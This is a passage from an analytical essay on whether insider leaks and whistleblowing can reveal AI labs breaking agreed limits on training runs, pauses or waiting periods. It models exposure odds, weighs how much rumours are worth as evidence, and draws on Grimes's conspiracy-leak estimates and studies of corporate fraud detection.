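| German wiki | None | Unknown | Outside researchers, then staff | About 4 months | Right | Tell, in time |
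| Soviet biological weapons | A treaty ban | Unknown share of up to 65,000 | Defector | 14 years 7 months | Right about the programme; some details probably wrong | Recognise, tell, in time |

All six accounts were right about the central fact, but they may overstate how accurate such accounts usually are, because people soon forget false rumours and nobody writes them up as cases. The evidence on how long breaches took to come out is more reliable, and it shows long delays. Even the quickest story, about GPT-4o, would have reached a rival only on the last day of a 60-day limit.

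### A simple model of exposure

Suppose k people know about a breach, and each independently has the same small chance, h, of disclosing it in any month. The chance that at least one of them has disclosed it by month t is 1 − e^(−kht), where e is about 2.718. The product kht is the expected number of disclosures by then.

For illustration, let h be 0.0005, so that one witness in 2,000 talks each month. Nobody has measured this rate at an AI lab. If 200 people know about a forbidden training run, kht over three months is 200 × 0.0005 × 3, or 0.3, which gives a 26% chance of exposure. If only 20 people know, the chance is 3%. Exposure becomes more likely than not after about seven months with 200 witnesses and after nearly six years with 20.

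International nuclear inspectors aim for a much higher chance of detection, about 90% for a significant diversion of nuclear material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025). At the illustrative rate, about 2,300 people would have to know about a breach for it to have a 90% chance of coming out within two months.

Even these figures overstate how well informal verification works, because they measure only the chance that someone talks. If only one disclosure in three reaches the rival and convinces it, the 26% falls to about 10%.

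### Why witnesses don't act independently

The formula assumes that each witness decides independently, but colleagues have the same managers and similar contracts, and they often like each other. Many also hold shares that would lose value if the news came out.

Suppose that in half of all breaches the staff are angry, and each discloses at twice the illustrative rate. In the other half, they are loyal and never talk. The average rate is still 0.0005 a month. Over three months, 200 witnesses would expose 23% of breaches, close to the original 26%. Over two years, they would expose 50%, compared with 91% in the original model. Adding witnesses can't raise the share above 50%, because in half of the cases none of them will speak.

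The rate of leaks also changes over time. OpenAI's lapses all came out within eight weeks of one another. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which uses a similar model, instead calls the process "memoryless", meaning that a leak is as likely in the first month as in the twentieth.

Some breaches may frighten the people who carry them out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty with commentary, relies partly on the chance that people working on a secret project will worry about where it leads. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* predicts that the risk of leaks will grow with the importance of the development and the number of people who know about it. Both ideas are plausible, but a lab can choose people who aren't worried.

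### What a rumour is worth

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that the other lab is cheating. The rival has a 50% chance of hearing a rumour of cheating if the lab is cheating, and a 10% chance of hearing a false one if the lab is honest.

In 100 such situations, the lab would cheat in ten, and five of those would produce a rumour. The lab would be honest in the other 90, and nine of those would produce a false rumour. The rival would therefore hear 14 rumours, five of them true, so hearing one raises the probability of cheating from 10% to about 36%. The rival would hear nothing in the remaining 86 situations, but the lab would be cheating in five of them, so silence lowers the probability only to about 6%.

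A rival that abandoned the limit at every rumour would be wrong nearly two times in three. A second rumour would raise the probability of a breach to 74% if it came from an independent source, but would add nothing if it came from the same one. When sources are anonymous, a rival can't easily tell whether two reports share one.

A 50% chance of hearing about a real breach is too high an estimate for a short limit. With 20 witnesses and the illustrative rate, the chance of a true disclosure within three months is only 3%. Baseless rumours can also circulate about a cheating lab, so the rival would hear something 13% of the time if the lab was cheating and 10% of the time if it wasn't. A rumour would raise the probability of cheating from 10% to only 12%, and hearing nothing would leave it close to 10%.

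### When the risk of exposure deters a lab

A lab that weighs only costs and benefits will keep its promise if

p × L > G,

where p is the chance of exposure in time for others to respond, L is what the lab would lose if that happened, and G is what it would gain from the breach. At the illustrative rate over three months, the loss has to be about four times the gain if 200 people know, and about 34 times the gain if 20 people know.

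So far, labs have lost little when their breaches came out. OpenAI paid no fine for its lapses of 2022 to 2024, and a 26% chance of paying SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is an expected cost of only $260,000. Under a joint limit, the rivals' response would probably matter far more than a fine, because a lab that cheated could lose most of its lead and any chance of a second agreement.

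Rivals weaken deterrence if they respond to every rumour, because they then punish honest labs too. In the example with 20 witnesses, an honest lab has a 10% chance of provoking a response and a cheating lab has a 13% chance. Cheating adds only three percentage points to the risk, so a lab may decide that it might as well cheat.

Deterrence also depends on how likely the lab's leaders think a leak is. An executive who has chosen 20 trusted people for a secret project may put the chance of a leak at zero, and could be wrong. A more nervous executive might overestimate it, since nobody can be sure in advance who will talk.

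### Grimes's estimates

Hardly anyone has tried to measure how fast secrets leak. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated the rate to show that huge conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, would have been exposed long ago. He calculated that if all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak had known about a hoax, the chance of exposure would have passed 95% in less than four years.

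Grimes estimated his leak rates from three real scandals. Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI. For each, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the secret came out, then calculated the lowest leak rate per person consistent with that assumption.

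The table applies the same method to the Soviet programme and the Superalignment team. The last column applies each rate to a hypothetical lab where 200 people knew about a three-month breach.

| Secret | People counted | Time until exposure | Yearly chance that one person exposes it | Chance of exposure with 200 people in three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | 32,500 | 14.6 years | 1 in 680,000 | Under 0.01% |
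| NSA surveillance | 30,000 | 6 years | 1 in 240,000 | 0.02% |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 years | 1 in 240,000 | 0.02% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 years | 1 in 4,100 | 1.2% |
| Illustrative rate | None | None | 1 in 170 | 26% |
| Superalignment shortfall | 25 | 10 months | 1 in 30 | 81% |

The highest rate is more than 20,000 times the lowest. Much of this gap comes from who Grimes counted. He thought that far fewer people knew about the NSA programme, but he counted the agency's entire staff to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt. In the FBI case he counted 500 forensic staff. If he had counted only the 28 analysts who examined hair samples, the rate would have been about one in 230, which is not far from the illustrative figure. But the scandal went beyond hair analysis, so 28 is probably too few.

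The Superalignment rate is encouraging for informal verification, but it comes from a single case in which the team's leaders had just resigned. The OpenAI staff who knew about the 2023 hack were slower to talk. If there were 300 of them, the same method gives each person about a one in 540 chance of talking per year. At that rate, 200 people would have about a 9% chance of exposing a breach within three months.

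### What was wrong with the formula

Grimes's original formula failed when the number of people in on the secret changed. It multiplied the whole period by the leak rate at the end, as if the final group had been there from the start. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, pointed out that when conspirators died off, the calculated chance that the secret had come out rose for some years and then fell. That is impossible, because a secret that has come out can't become secret again.

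Grimes's *Correction* (2016) adds up the risk over time instead. His results for groups of constant size, on which his conclusions rested, did not change. A one-off event whose participants were 40 years old on average could now involve about 1,328 people before the risk of exposure within ten years passed 5%, up from his original limit of around 650.

The correction matters for labs because a secret project usually grows. Suppose 20 people know about a forbidden training run when it starts, and the number rises steadily to 200 over three months. The original method would count 200 people for the whole period and give a 26% chance of exposure. Adding up the months each person has known gives 15%. Staff who leave still count, since they still know about the run.

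Other critics in the same discussion made an objection that no correction could fix. They said that three cases were too few and that one of Grimes's rates was more than 50 times the other two. The journal's handling editor replied that three estimates were better than none and that Grimes had used the lowest of them.

### Leaks that changed nothing

*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) shows that even in Grimes's own examples, a single leak wasn't always enough to expose a secret, though Grimes assumes it is. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also came forward. Newspapers reported some of this and Congress took an interest, but little changed until Snowden produced documents in 2013.

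Doctors had published results from the Tuskegee study in medical journals. A group of Black professionals, including an employee of the Public Health Service, sent the New York Times and the Washington Post an editorial condemning the study, and nothing happened. Buxtun tried several times before he succeeded.

A rival might also disbelieve an engineer who tells it about a forbidden training run. What matters to the rival is therefore how often people make convincing disclosures, which may be far less often than they talk.

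Hagen also borrows the philosopher David Coady's point that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their purpose, so exposure years later doesn't mean that they failed. Ross (2022), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, finds the argument that "someone would have talked" weak for recent secrets, because insiders may hesitate for a long time and investigations are slow. It is also weak for small groups that never need to recruit anyone else. A lab that uses a new model early, during a 60-day waiting period, would have both advantages.

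### Who exposes corporate fraud

A cheating lab is more like a company that commits fraud than like a spy. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, drawing on about 800 news articles for each. Someone other than the company's management brought 152 of them to light. Employees were the largest group but accounted for only 17% of those cases. The media and industry regulators each accounted for 13%, and auditors for about 10%.

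The employees' share may be too low, because a reporter or investor credited with finding a fraud may have had a secret tip from an employee. Still, outsiders of several kinds exposed most of these frauds. Investors who bet on falling share prices, for example, exposed about 14%. Far fewer people make a living by monitoring voluntary promises between AI labs.

Financial rewards clearly encouraged employees to expose fraud. In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The victim of health care fraud is often the government, and someone who reports it can claim 15% to 30% of the money recovered. The successful claimants in the study received an average of $46.7 million. By contrast, Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the legal protections Congress gave corporate whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect. Among employees who gave their names,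 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

If rewards tripled the illustrative rate, 200 witnesses would have a 59% chance of exposing a breach within three months. With 20 witnesses, the chance would still be 9%.

Half of the auditors who exposed a client's fraud lost that client within about a year, compared with roughly 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way. An AI evaluator whose access depends on the lab's goodwill has a similar reason to be careful about exposing a breach.

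### How much stays hidden

A list of exposed breaches is misleading about how soon breaches come out, as well as how many there are. Suppose that a third of all breaches come out, after three months on average, and the rest never do. Someone who studied only the exposed ones would conclude that breaches usually come out in about three months, though most never do. Grimes acknowledges that working from exposed cases could make his leak rates too high. Dyck and colleagues note that a list of public scandals also leaves out wrongdoing that a company caught and corrected early, so it can make internal controls look worse than they are.

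To estimate the hidden part, researchers need a period when scrutiny suddenly increases sharply. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023), Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron. About a fifth of large listed American companies had used Andersen. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, they all had to find new auditors, who had a strong incentive to look for old frauds. Reporters and investors were looking too.

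The method compares frauds that began before the scandal. Suppose that 3% of Andersen's former clients turned out to have committed fraud, compared with 1% of other companies. If both groups cheated equally often and the extra scrutiny found every fraud among Andersen's clients, ordinary scrutiny caught one fraud in three. The first assumption seems reasonable, because Andersen's clients had shown no more signs of fraud than other companies in the years before the scandal. The second is probably too optimistic, and if the new auditors missed some frauds, the true detection rate is lower than one in three.

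About one-third of frauds come to light in normal times, by the best estimate (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). Estimates range from 29% to 52% depending on how misconduct is defined. If breaches of AI promises came out equally often, hearing of no breach would lower a rival's estimate of the chance that a lab had broken its promise from 10% to only about 7%.

The comparison with AI labs is loose. Fraud is illegal, and listed companies must publish audited accounts, so fraud should be easier to catch than a broken safety promise. But few companies attract as many reporters as OpenAI. No AI lab has been through anything quite like the Andersen episode.

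### Which promises insiders can check

A year-long ban on training runs above a certain size is close to the best case for exposing a breach. Breaking it takes many people, the run lasts for months, and anyone who knows the limit can recognise a breach. At the illustrative rate, 200 witnesses give a 70% chance of exposure within the year. It would also be difficult, though not impossible, to hide a site with the power of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that, of the 20.2 million AI chips produced, investigators can trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and probably many of the rest.

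A breach of a three-month pause in training would have the same kind of witnesses but much less time to come out. A rival has perhaps a one-in-four chance of hearing about it before the pause ends, and would still need time to respond.

Breaches of spending promises are hard to expose for another reason, which is that the promises can be vague. At the illustrative rate, 25 people who can see how much computing power a safety team gets have a 45% chance of exposing a shortfall within four years. But if the promise is as vague as OpenAI's 20% pledge, precise wording would help more than extra witnesses.

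A skipped safety test is easy to recognise if the lab has named the test and the date. Perhaps only 30 people would know about it, and they would have about a 16% chance of exposing it within a year. By then the model would probably be on sale, so the news could damage the lab's reputation but couldn't stop the release.

Breaches of limits on research are the hardest to detect. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), data centres and chips are the only parts of AI development with a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips. If five people use a new model during a 60-day waiting period, the chance that one of them discloses it in time is about 0.5% at the illustrative rate and about 3% at the much higher rate of the Superalignment case.

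Exposing a breach late is more useful if the labs expect to keep making agreements. If twenty people saw a lab break one waiting period, there would be about a 21% chance that at least one of them would expose it within two years. Two years is far too late to enforce that waiting period, but the news could still affect the next one. A lab that cheats every time it trains a new model creates new witnesses each time, unless it keeps using the same few people.
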